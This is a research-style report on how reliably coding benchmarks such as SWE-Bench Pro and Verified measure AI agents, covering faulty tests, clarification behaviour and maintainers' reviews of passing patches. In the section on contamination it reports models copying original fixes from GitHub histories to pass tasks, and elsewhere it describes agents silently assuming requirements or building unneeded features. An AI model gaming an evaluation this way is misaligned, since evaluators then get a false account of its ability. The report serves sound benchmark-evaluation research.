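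The simplest way for a model to pass a broken task is through weak tests, which accept incomplete solutions as well as correct ones. But weak tests can't account for all the extra points. Even if the model passed every task with low-coverage tests, tasks with other faults would still have to account for at least 3.6 points by the agents' count, or about 5 by the engineers'.

Some of those points may come from lucky guesses. A strict test can require one of several reasonable choices, such as a particular order for a list, and a model that happens to make that choice passes. Others may come from memory, as with `edit_only`.

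Models may also have looked up the answers. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that copied the original solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With access to GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The other 114 tasks account for 15.6 points of its score, although it may not be the model that scored 80.3%.

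### How many failures were correct solutions

The audits show that many tests could reject correct work, but not how often they did. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) investigated this using solutions from the 30 best public submissions to Verified. They gave two models each task's problem statement and tests, asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass, and flagged the task if both answered no. On 206 tasks where earlier evidence showed whether the tests were too strict, this method caught 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

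The method flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro. On average, the 30 submissions passed 31% of the flagged Verified tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but the gap was more than 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty.

Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict requirements in the flagged tests, and reran 2,186 solutions that had failed tests of the new behaviour without breaking anything that worked before. With the looser tests, 1,331 of them (61%) passed.

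In pylint-4661, for example, a user wanted the program to stop storing data in `~/.pylint.d` and follow a standard that puts such data under `~/.local/share`. The original test requires the folder for temporary cache files instead. All 30 submissions failed that test but passed the looser version.

Some solutions passed only because the new tests were too weak. The looser test for pylint-4661 would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, a folder that the user's report doesn't support. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed solutions then passed. Most of these solutions came from five tasks, and in four of those tasks the solutions that Aggarwal and Hu inspected had missed a related case. They therefore treat their corrected scores as an upper limit.

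Together, the 30 submissions made 15,000 attempts and failed 3,838 of them. If all 1,331 reversals were false rejections, they would account for 35% of the recorded failures, and the average error rate would fall from 25.6% to 16.7%.

False passes, by contrast, make error rates look too low. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a study that added stronger tests to Verified. These tests rejected about 20% of the solutions that had passed in 30 leading submissions. Removing a fifth of the passes would raise the average error rate from 25.6% to about 40%. Applying both corrections gives about 32%, which is still higher than the published rate. This estimate is rough because the two studies may not have used the same 30 submissions and some of the stronger tests may themselves reject correct work. Even a correct solution may not be good enough for a project, as METR found when maintainers reviewed solutions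 that had passed.

### A repaired benchmark

In October 2026, Scale AI responded with a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, so they changed or dropped 66% of the benchmark, about twice the share that OpenAI had called broken.

| Main fault | Tasks repaired or removed |
|---|---|
| Grading program or computing environment | 247 |
| Requirement missing from the problem statement | 141 |
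| Tests too weak or focused on incidental details | 34 |
| Problem statement gives away the solution | 22 |
| Problem statement contradicts the tests | 15 |
| Other | 21 |

The difference comes mainly from faults in the grading program or computing environment. In some tasks, the grader ran a project's entire test suite and ran out of memory, regardless of the solution's quality. Epoch AI leaves 16 Verified tasks out of its own runs because they don't run reliably on its computers. Excluding tasks with these faults and those in the "other" group leaves 212 tasks, or 29%, which is close to OpenAI's estimate.

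Where a requirement was missing, the engineers usually added it to the problem statement and did not change the tests. One task required a list of the applications installed on a Mac, with the folder name used for any application whose name couldn't be read. Several models therefore reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test required `Sample`. The repaired statement specifies that the `.app` ending must be removed. All five systems shown for this task failed it before the repair and solved it afterward.

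A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then wrote a program from each repaired statement. A repair counted only if that program passed the hidden tests.

Claude Opus 5 failed four of the 642 tasks in the new version, an error rate of 0.6%. GPT-6 Astra failed 3.1%, and the weakest of the 11 systems, Claude Haiku 5.5, failed 12.8%. These rates are below the 19.7% error rate of the model that scored 80.3%, but many of these systems are also newer than that model.

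The new rates may be too low. The original fixes are still public and older than the models, so the models may have memorized them. The hidden tests still come from those fixes, and an audit may miss some weak tests. The task selection also somewhat favours Claude Opus 5, because Dan and colleagues used its failures and those of GPT-5.6 to find tasks to repair or remove. This can't explain all of the improvement, since Claude Fable 5.1 was not used in that step and had a failure rate of only 0.9%.

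The low rates also apply only to tasks whose detailed descriptions state nearly everything that the tests check. GPT-6 Astra failed 45% of the browser-game tasks described earlier, which required it to build a whole program.

Newer benchmarks have similar faults. Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE. *TestJack* (2026) classifies 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks as underspecified, because each has a requirement that is missing from the problem statement and that most passing models skipped. *Veritas* (2026) tested DeepSWE for false passes by removing one piece of the reference patch at a time. In 36 of 106 tasks, the tests gave full marks to an incomplete patch.

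Tasks used to train models have the same problem. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,265 tasks from a collection called SWE-Gym and judged that the tests in 1,091 (48%) reject a reasonable alternative solution. For each of those tasks, a model wrote such a solution, which failed the tests, but models also decided whether the solution was reasonable.

### How a person would do on the same tasks

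A skilled developer given only the same text would also fail many of these tasks. For example, no one could infer the name `get_annotation` from the report for pylint-4551. In 2024, OpenAI expected a typical software engineer to fail some of the tasks, and its February 2026 audit described the faulty ones as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable person.

Suppose a developer writes a correct solution to every task in the original SWE-Bench Pro but never guesses a hidden requirement. The developer passes the sound tasks and the broken tasks whose tests have low coverage, but fails the other broken tasks. The developer's error rate would be 23% by the agents' count and 25% by the engineers' count. Both rates are higher than the model's published error rate of 19.7%, so the model would appear to make fewer mistakes than the developer, even though all the developer's solutions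 were correct.

Real developers would guess some of the requirements, and those who knew the project might remember the original fix, just as a model can. They would also make their own mistakes. We can't estimate a human error rate from the engineers who worked from the repaired statements, because Dan and colleagues kept a repair only if the engineer's program passed. In ordinary work, a developer could avoid some of these failures by asking the person who reported the problem what they wanted.

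## What people and agents do when the task leaves something out

Information a programmer needs can be missing from the problem statement, like the two-digit years in the date example, or ambiguous, meaning that the wording allows more than one reasonable reading. If the user had asked only for "dates with slashes", without adding that the day comes first, 03/04/2026 could mean 3 April or 4 March.

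In either case the programmer can look for the answer in the code, ask someone, or assume an answer. The invoicing program may already print dates with the day first, which would settle the question in a minute. Asking takes longer and works only if somebody replies, so it doesn't help with the faulty tasks in most benchmarks. Assuming is fastest and often turns out right. A programmer who writes "I assumed the day comes first" in the pull request also gives the reviewer a chance to object. A silent assumption is more dangerous because the code runs, the programmer's own tests are based on the same assumption and pass, and the reviewer may not realise there was a choice to make.

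### How often agents ask

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains seven versions of each of 48 tasks that agents carry out with tools, such as setting directory permissions or writing reports from access logs. One version is complete. In each of the other six, one kind of information is either ambiguous or missing: the goal (what to produce), the context (which files or sources to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not do). In a file-counting task, for example, the complete version asks for an exact line count, the version with an ambiguous goal asks for a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal names the file but not what to do with it.

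Five models tried every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent completed the original task and followed all its original constraints, including any left out of that version.

| Version of the task | Completed | Kept to constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
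| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An ambiguous goal cut the success rate by 51.5 percentage points, and a missing goal cut it by 64. When constraints were missing, the agents completed as many tasks as before, but every completed run broke a rule that the task no longer mentioned. For instance, the complete version of a scheduling task prohibited access to secret material, and the other version omitted that rule. A person who had never heard of the rule might also have broken it, so most of these failures are due to the problem statement, although a careful person might ask before opening a file of passwords.

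When information was ambiguous or missing, agents in three of the harnesses asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of runs. In the fourth, NullClaw, the same five models asked in 26.6% of such runs. The rate of asking therefore depends partly on the harness, and a team may be able to raise it by changing the harness.

Nobody replied to these requests, so Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved. They replaced the result of each run that asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. The estimated gain is

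*gain* = *C* × (*F* − *J*)

where *C* is the share of runs that asked, *F* is the success rate those runs would have had with full information, and *J* is the success rate they actually had.

Answers would have recovered 38% of the loss from a missing goal, but only 13% from an ambiguous goal and 4% from missing constraints. The formula links this difference to how often agents asked. The gain can't be larger than *C*, so agents must have asked in at least 24% of the runs with a missing goal. When constraints were missing, no run succeeded, so a gain of 3.2 points implies that agents asked in only about 4% or 5% of runs. Agents have to ask for a missing goal or invent one before they can start, but they can finish the job without noticing that a constraint is missing.

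The estimates are probably somewhat high, because they assume that the user would have answered fully and that the agent would then have worked as well as if it had known everything from the start. The models (from the DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 families) are also not the newest, and each run had a five-minute limit.

Success on complete tasks predicted success on the other versions poorly. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates on the complete versions but the lowest average success rates across the other six versions.

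### Silent assumptions and poor questions

In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) studied how agents go wrong when they should ask for clarification. They rewrote 750 programming problems in three ways: removing the goal, removing a requirement, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. They told 11 agents to ask about anything unclear and not to guess, and a script supplied the answers. The results therefore show how well agents ask when told to, not how often they would ask by default.

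Li and colleagues identify three kinds of failure:

- The agent silently assumes an answer. Asked to "clean up" some data, for example, it deletes every row with a missing value. This was the most common failure when the agent gave only one reply.
- The agent asks a question that is too general to help, such as "Can you provide more details?"
- The agent invents a requirement, for example by announcing that it will assume the data is already sorted.

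An announced assumption is less harmful than a silent one, because the user can still correct it.

One of the vague tasks was "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'." GPT-5 Coder asked whether "organize" meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder asked how the items were structured and how to handle the ID, and asked about order only on its third turn. CodeLlama-70B sorted the list in ascending order without asking any questions.

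Li and colleagues count CodeLlama's reply as a failure. But the original task, as they quote it, says only to sort by the "id" key and doesn't give an order either. Ascending order is the usual default, so CodeLlama's guess may well have been right. An agent that asks about every such detail would waste the user's time, so it needs to recognise which assumptions could cause serious problems if they are wrong.

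Agents differed widely in how many of the missing details they recovered over a conversation. GPT-5 Coder recovered 95%, while CodeLlama recovered 39%. GPT-5 Coder asked several questions in one message, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder tended to ask one, wait for the answer and then ask another.

In a separate test, GPT-4o solved 89% of the problems when it had the missing information and 9% when it had to write code from the unclear version. This difference is weak evidence about the model's ability, because reviewers had checked that nobody could solve the unclear versions without making assumptions. The success rate was slightly lower for problems with vague terms, at 6.7%, than for those with missing goals or requirements. As in Huang and colleagues' estimates for goals, ambiguity was hard to overcome, perhaps because a vague word, unlike missing information, still suggests an answer.

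*ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) reports that nearly all the models it tested asked fewer questions than the task required and often went straight to writing code. Letting the models reason first improved their code but didn't make them ask more questions.

### Which questions help

Asking more questions helps only if the user can answer them and the answers matter for the fix. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tested this by having a model rewrite reports from SWE-bench Verified without certain kinds of information, such as error messages or the expected behaviour. On a sample of 700 rewritten reports, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

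Error information, such as a crash message, had the strongest link with success. It often points to the file and line where the problem occurred. Guidance on how to make the fix came second, and the expected behaviour was more weakly linked. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is only a rough guide.

One of three models could ask a simulated user questions before the agent began work on each of 250 rewritten reports. The three included CLARITI, a small model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues had trained to ask for useful information that a typical user would know.

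| Who asked the questions | Questions per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI's questions recovered three-quarters of the loss. CLARITI and GPT-5 differed by only three tasks, so the main result is that CLARITI did about as well with 41% fewer questions. It used 26% of its questions to ask about error information, compared with 10% for GPT-5.

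One report concerned unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots, an example that reproduced the problem and the software versions. GPT-5's questions included whether the spaces were explicit in the intermediate file or came from the typesetting program, which an ordinary user is unlikely to know. Users could generally answer questions about things they could see or copy, such as an error message or a version number, but rarely questions about the program's internal workings.

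An agent can gain very little from asking poor questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also trained a version of CLARITI without rewarding it for asking questions that users could answer. The agent solved 24.4% of tasks with that version's questions, hardly more than with no questions.

The simulated user knew exactly what was in the full report, while a real user may know more or less. The agent was also fairly weak, since it solved fewer than half the tasks even with the full report. Stronger agents might need fewer answers because they can find more in the code.

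*SWE-Clar* (2026) found that agents completed more tasks when they asked all their questions before coding than when they could keep asking while they worked. Two models each tried 100 tasks both ways. One model completed 30 tasks only with questions first and seven only with continued questions. For the other, the numbers were 29 and three. Agents that can ask later may start with an assumption and keep code built on it, but the counts alone don't show that this is the reason.

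### Wording and the structure of the code

These experiments deliberately removed information from tasks. In ordinary collections of tasks, differences in wording explain much less of why an agent succeeds or fails. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) analysed 45,769 tasks that an agent using the model Qwen3-Coder had tried, usually several times each. They used features of the reference patch, the project's files and folders, and the wording of the task to try to predict whether at least one attempt would succeed.

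Each prediction's score was the chance that it would rank a random solved task above a random unsolved one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect prediction scores 1.

| Features used for the prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| Wording only | 0.599 |
| Project only | 0.839 |
| Reference patch only | 0.846 |
| Project and reference patch | 0.861 |
| All three | 0.863 |

Wording alone predicted difficulty little better than guesswork and added almost nothing to the other two. The strongest signs of a hard task were how many lines the reference patch deleted, how many separate places it changed and how far apart those places were. The score for the project features may be too high, because tasks from the same project could appear in both the predictor's training and test data, so it may partly have learned to recognise difficult projects.

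Wording mattered most for tasks of medium difficulty, but even there it had less influence than its share of the features would suggest. At least one wording feature was among the five most influential for 70.3% of medium tasks, compared with 26.8% of easy tasks and 6.8% of hard ones. Half of the 54 features described wording, so five picked at random would include at least one wording feature 97% of the time.

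This is consistent with the finding that a missing goal ruins most attempts, because Al-Haque and Johnson measured the form of the sentences, such as how many pronouns they contained and how many things each pronoun could refer to. A short, well-written report can score well on these features and still leave out the one requirement that a hidden test checks. The study suggests that clearer sentences alone won't help much with a change that affects many parts of a large project. It doesn't show how often tasks lack necessary information, or how much that hurts the results.

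### Requests that need an engineer's judgement

An experienced engineer can fill some gaps without asking, by investigating the code and thinking through the consequences of a change. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do the same. Engineers at staff level (a senior technical rank) or above wrote its 60 tasks, 38 of them in private production codebases. The requests are deliberately incomplete, such as "Make this faster" or "Can we safely cache this?"

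A model grades each attempt against hidden criteria, 1,287 in all. An attempt passes only if it meets all of the most important criteria, which average about six per task. More than half of these concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent warned about a risk or truthfully reported what it had checked.

Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of attempts, the highest rate of the 19 models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 50.6%, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 33.9%, and 13 of the models passed less than 19%.

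In one task, the user asks the agent to fix a typo in a configuration file. The fix changes one line, but applying it could replace a load balancer, the component that distributes traffic among servers. To pass, the agent has to notice this and warn the user before applying the fix.

The opposite mistake is to build something unnecessary. A user of a charitable-giving app asked for a way to split donations among several organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built one, with a new interface and database structure, and all 267 of its tests passed. But the app already had this feature, and the model had come across the code for it. It would have been more useful to point this out and ask what else the user needed. A reviewer who checked only whether the new code worked would have missed the mistake.

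Each task started from a place where a leading model had failed, so the results, like CQBench's, are not general error rates. Heiner and colleagues don't report how human engineers would do, and many engineers might also miss the load balancer. The agents couldn't ask questions while working, since a question in the final report ended the attempt.

The grading adds further uncertainty. In a check on a wider set of tasks, two software engineers agreed on 85% of the verdicts on individual criteria. Changing one verdict on an important criterion can turn a pass into a failure, so another grader might have passed different attempts.

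### People and unclear requirements

Researchers have rarely counted how often developers ask questions before they start coding. The closest figures come from *Detecting Speech Act Types in Developer Question/Answer Conversations During Bug Repair* (2018), in which programmers spent two hours fixing bugs with a simulated assistant. They asked 12.8 questions each on average, and everyone asked at least three. Just over half of the questions asked for clarification, though some of those were about the study or the assistant's abilities. The counts cover the whole session, not just the time before coding, and programmers probably ask more questions of an assistant whose job is to answer them than they would of a busy colleague.

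Comparing these figures with the agents' 10% would be misleading, because the programmers had someone to answer their questions and the agents did not. The agent-building test described earlier is a fairer comparison, and in that test people drew out more of the withheld requirements than the models did.

Unclear requirements also limit what careful development can achieve. In *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter examined 7,545 defects from a company that spent 20 years building a 7.7-million-line inventory system. Over those years, the company rose from the bottom to the top of a standard five-level scale of how disciplined a development process is. Before each project, the company and its customer rated how ambiguous the requirements were.

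Among projects with clear requirements, an estimated 64% of defects found before delivery were severe at the lowest level of process discipline, compared with 47% at the highest. (A severe defect crashes the system or stops an important function from working.) Among projects with ambiguous requirements, the share hardly differed between levels. Harter and colleagues suggest that a disciplined process helps less when it isn't clear what the software should do.

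The evidence is weaker for defects found after delivery. Their severity also fell as the process improved, but the statistical test showed no clear difference between ambiguous and unambiguous requirements. The study covers only one company. It also measures the share of defects that were severe, so it doesn't show that ambiguous requirements lead to more defects.

When developers hand work to an agent, they have to supply the information the task leaves out. Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, observed this at a company that programs industrial robots. Four experienced engineers worked on six kinds of task, half with an agent and half without. Eight weeks later, three of them did similar tasks with the two halves swapped. The agent ran in Claude Code with an open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, because the company couldn't send customers' code to an outside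 service.

On the first day, the engineers' most common complaint was that the agent made errors, with four mentions. On the second day, they rarely mentioned its errors, and their most common complaint was the difficulty of explaining the task to it, also with four mentions. By then the researchers had given the agent the robot language's manual and the same task descriptions the engineers had. The engineers wrote that the agent needed exact prompts and had access only to the code, not the real conditions around the robot. A description that is complete for an engineer who knows the equipment can therefore be incomplete for an agent.

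Fewer reports of agent errors didn't mean better results. Over the two days, the engineers finished 4 of 21 tasks in time with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. The figures come from only a few people and an older model, so they can't show how agents perform in general. The new set-up may also explain part of the change between the two days.

Three of the four tasks that engineers finished with the agent involved writing movement routines between every pair of positions in a given set. This work is repetitive, and an engineer can describe it exactly.

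## Why reviewers reject code that passes its tests

Maintainers sometimes reject a change that solves the stated problem and passes every hidden test, because they will have to read, repair and extend the code for years, and tests check only what it does when it runs. In March 2026, METR published a measurement of how often this happens, based on maintainers' reviews of model-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified tasks.

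### How the reviews worked

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). These projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. By METR's counts for the individual models, 265 of these had passed the hidden tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them for a separate check.

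The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human reference patches, which the projects had already merged. They knew that people had written some of the pull requests, but METR didn't reveal which ones. They also didn't know that their projects had already accepted those patches.

Hiding the author matters because some maintainers judge code partly by where they think it came from. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) covers pull requests that maintainers had labelled as low-quality AI output. Most maintainers gave no reason, and the others' reasons ranged from failed builds to a feeling that the code looked AI-generated. METR's reviewers could still have guessed some authors from the style, or recognised a human fix that is now part of their project.

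The maintainers reviewed the code on GitHub, in private copies of each project as it stood before the fix. They had no continuous integration, the system that normally runs a project's tests and style checks automatically on each pull request, so METR told them that the code had passed an automated grader. Nobody had told the agents to write proper tests, so METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing ones, which favoured the models.

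The maintainer accepted each pull request or asked for changes, and also estimated, from 0% to 100%, how far along the patch was towards being mergeable.

### Maintainers refused a third of the human changes

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human reference patches, or about 32 of the 47, although their own projects had merged all of them. On average they rated these patches as 90% of the way to a mergeable change, and they rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way there. They must therefore have rejected at least 17% of the patches despite considering them nearly finished.

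METR attributes part of this to personal judgement. Other causes are possible. A project's standards may have changed since the original merge, and the first reviewers had automatic checks and often a long discussion to guide them. Some reference patches may contain faults that the first reviewers missed. Because each patch normally had only one reviewer, the study doesn't show how often two current maintainers would disagree about the same code.

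Rejection is also weak evidence of a fault when the comparison doesn't involve models. *MathlibPR* (2026), a benchmark based on a library of computer-checked mathematics, includes an audit of 30 randomly chosen pull requests that were never merged. The records contained a technical objection to 20 of them, and only 16 of those objections applied to the version examined.

If maintainers refuse a third of good human work, they would presumably refuse a third of equally good model work. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by the human rate. If reviewers accept a share *r* of mergeable patches and refuse all others, their acceptance rate *A* is *r* times the true share of mergeable patches, *M*, so

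*M* = *A*/*r*

With *r* at 68%, a model whose patches are accepted 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 0.34/0.68, or 50%.

The adjustment can be wrong in either direction. If reviewers sometimes accept patches they shouldn't, the adjusted score is too high. If they recognised some of the human patches and judged them more leniently, the 68% baseline is too high and the models' adjusted scores are too low. The baseline also comes from only 47 patches, so sampling error alone gives it a range of about 54% to 80%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

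### The gap between tests and maintainers

Across the five models, the test score was on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted score from the maintainers. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The approximate rates behind these averages can be calculated from the two gaps and the human baseline.

| | Five models, average | Reference patches |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% | 100% |
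| Passed the tests and a maintainer accepted | 23% | 68% |
| Acceptance as a share of the human rate | 34% | 100% |

Maintainers accepted about 40% of the model patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. After adjusting for the human acceptance rate, about 42% of the passing model patches were not good enough to merge, which METR describes as roughly half. The gap is real, but its size is uncertain. The adjusted gap would be about 15 points if the true human baseline were 54%, and about 29 points if it were 80%.

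The gap was 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference may reflect how strict those two people were as much as differences between the projects.

Much of the gap remains under a more lenient standard. When METR counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. Roughly a third of the gap therefore came from patches that needed only finishing touches, and the rest from patches that maintainers thought needed more work.

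### What the maintainers objected to

Reviewers rejected code because it didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality, which included being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. The mix of these reasons varied by model.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers more often found that its passing patches didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was hardly higher, but it wrote working patches for many tasks on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, and the only fault in these patches was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was substantially worse.

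METR also estimated the length of task, in working time for a person, at which each model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Task length by tests | Task length by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
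| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the maintainers' standard, even though it passed twice as many tests. SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length to give reliable estimates, in minutes, of how long a task the models could handle, but METR is confident that the test results greatly overstate it.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, and many of the style problems reviewers complained about take minutes to fix. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the quality problems, and doesn't interpret the rejections as a limit on what the models could do.

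### Which problems tests could have caught

A test can catch a patch that doesn't solve the problem, but only if somebody thinks of the case the patch misses, such as 29/02/2100 in the date example. Tests can also catch damage to other code. SWE-bench runs only some of a project's test files, so the full set might have exposed some of the breakages that the maintainers found by reading.

Poor quality is different because the code may behave exactly as it should. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, give an example from a C++ project. The task was to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning the program prints. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly wrote code like this (the text here is shortened):

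```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

The second line bypasses the new function and writes directly to the error output. Today both lines appear in the same place, so no test of the output can distinguish this version from one that uses `LOG_WARNING()` throughout. If a developer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The project's maintainer had required the code to use the function correctly before it could be merged.

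Other automatic checks can find some quality problems. Lu and colleagues run each project's build and style checks, limit which files a patch may change and by how much, and run the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail. For readability and design, they have a language model compare the patch with criteria written by a maintainer. METR's study lacked style checks, so maintainers may have objected to problems that a computer would normally have reported first.

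Unneeded code is hard to remove automatically. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) counted 2,717 unneeded pieces of code in 6,724 patches that passed their tests. A simulated clean-up guided by the agents' own tests removed 70% of those pieces, but about 13% of the patches then stopped passing. The agents' tests didn't cover everything the patches needed to do, so a person would still have to decide what to remove.

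### One valid patch wrongly failed in 27 tasks

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. Maintainers checked this assumption by reviewing 31 such patches from 27 tasks, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one task (3.7%). This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, which found serious faults in 59.4% of the hardest tasks in the same benchmark.

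OpenAI counted tasks with faults, most of which could make the tests reject correct work. METR counted patches that failed the tests but that maintainers would accept, so these had to be good enough to merge as well as correct. Maintainers accepted about 40% of the model patches that passed the tests. If correct patches that failed the tests were of similar quality, one acceptance would correspond to two or three correct patches, or roughly 9% of the 27 tasks.

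The reviewers also judged by different standards. OpenAI's engineers asked whether the problem statement contained what the tests required, while maintainers know what their project needs. If a patch failed a test of two-digit years in the date example, OpenAI's engineers would blame the task. A maintainer might still reject the patch, and METR would then count the test result as correct.

The tasks and models differed too. OpenAI chose tasks because o3 often failed them. Faulty tests account for a larger share of failures as models improve, because a better model fails fewer of the tasks with sound tests. If a model fails all 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty, they make up 41% of its failures when it fails 200 of the 500 tasks in total, and 86% when it fails only 95.

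Finally, 27 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. METR hadn't chosen the patches at random, and even a random sample with one wrong verdict in 27 would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 19%. The assumption made little difference to METR's results for models released in 2024 and 2025, but it would be riskier for current models, whose few failures are more likely to involve faulty tests.

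### Larger tasks in an earlier study

In METR's August 2025 *Research Update*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. On average, 38% of the model's attempts passed the developers' own tests. METR's staff then examined 15 of its pull requests, each for a different task, and judged that none could be merged without changes.

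| Problem | In the 11 that failed the tests | In the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Apart from a faulty main function, the problems were about as common in the pull requests that passed their tests as in those that failed. METR estimated that the four that passed would need an average of 26 more minutes of work each, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task.

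Reviewers accepted a smaller share of passing patches in August than in March, when maintainers accepted about 40%. The standard was higher in August, because missing tests counted against a pull request. The changes were also much larger, with the human versions averaging over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in March. Chance may have played a part. If each passing pull request had a 40% chance of acceptance, all four would still be refused about 13% of the time. The reviewers in August were also METR's own staff, who did not maintain the projects and knew that a model had written the code.

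### Evidence on newer models

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the March study, is now several generations old. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research reports, included no repeat of the study with newer models. The acceptance rates therefore describe models from 2024 and 2025.

METR found only weak evidence that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR left out GPT-5. The blog Entropic Thoughts reanalysed the results and concluded that models had not improved at programming for more than a year, because a flat line predicted the later acceptance rates better than a rising one. Five models are too few to support that conclusion.

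Later reports also point to improvement. METR (2026) found signs that recent models speed developers up, whereas early-2025 models slowed experienced developers down. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of pull requests to one open-source project now involve AI. De Icaza also reports that AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right over the past year. This is one maintainer's impression, without a count of how many contributions were accepted.

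The closest thing to a repeat is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and decided which faults would stop a merge. A patch with any such fault scores zero, and other patches lose points for smaller faults. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, and Grok 4.7, in third place, 28.6%. Since no patch can score more than 100%, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's attempts must have had no fault that would stop a merge.

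This figure can't be compared directly with METR's 23%, because the FrontierCode tasks are larger and a weighted score is not an acceptance rate. FrontierCode also has no human baseline. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because audits found unusual cases that the original missed. Some of the original human changes might therefore have failed the same criteria.

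Merge rates on GitHub are a poor substitute for blind review, because often nobody but the submitter reviews the code. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) sampled 2,019 pull requests made with Claude Code. The submitters merged 95% of them themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. Refusals are hard to interpret too. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 agent-written pull requests and concluded that the outcome alone was not enough to judge an agent, since some refusals had more to do with a project's workflow than with the code.

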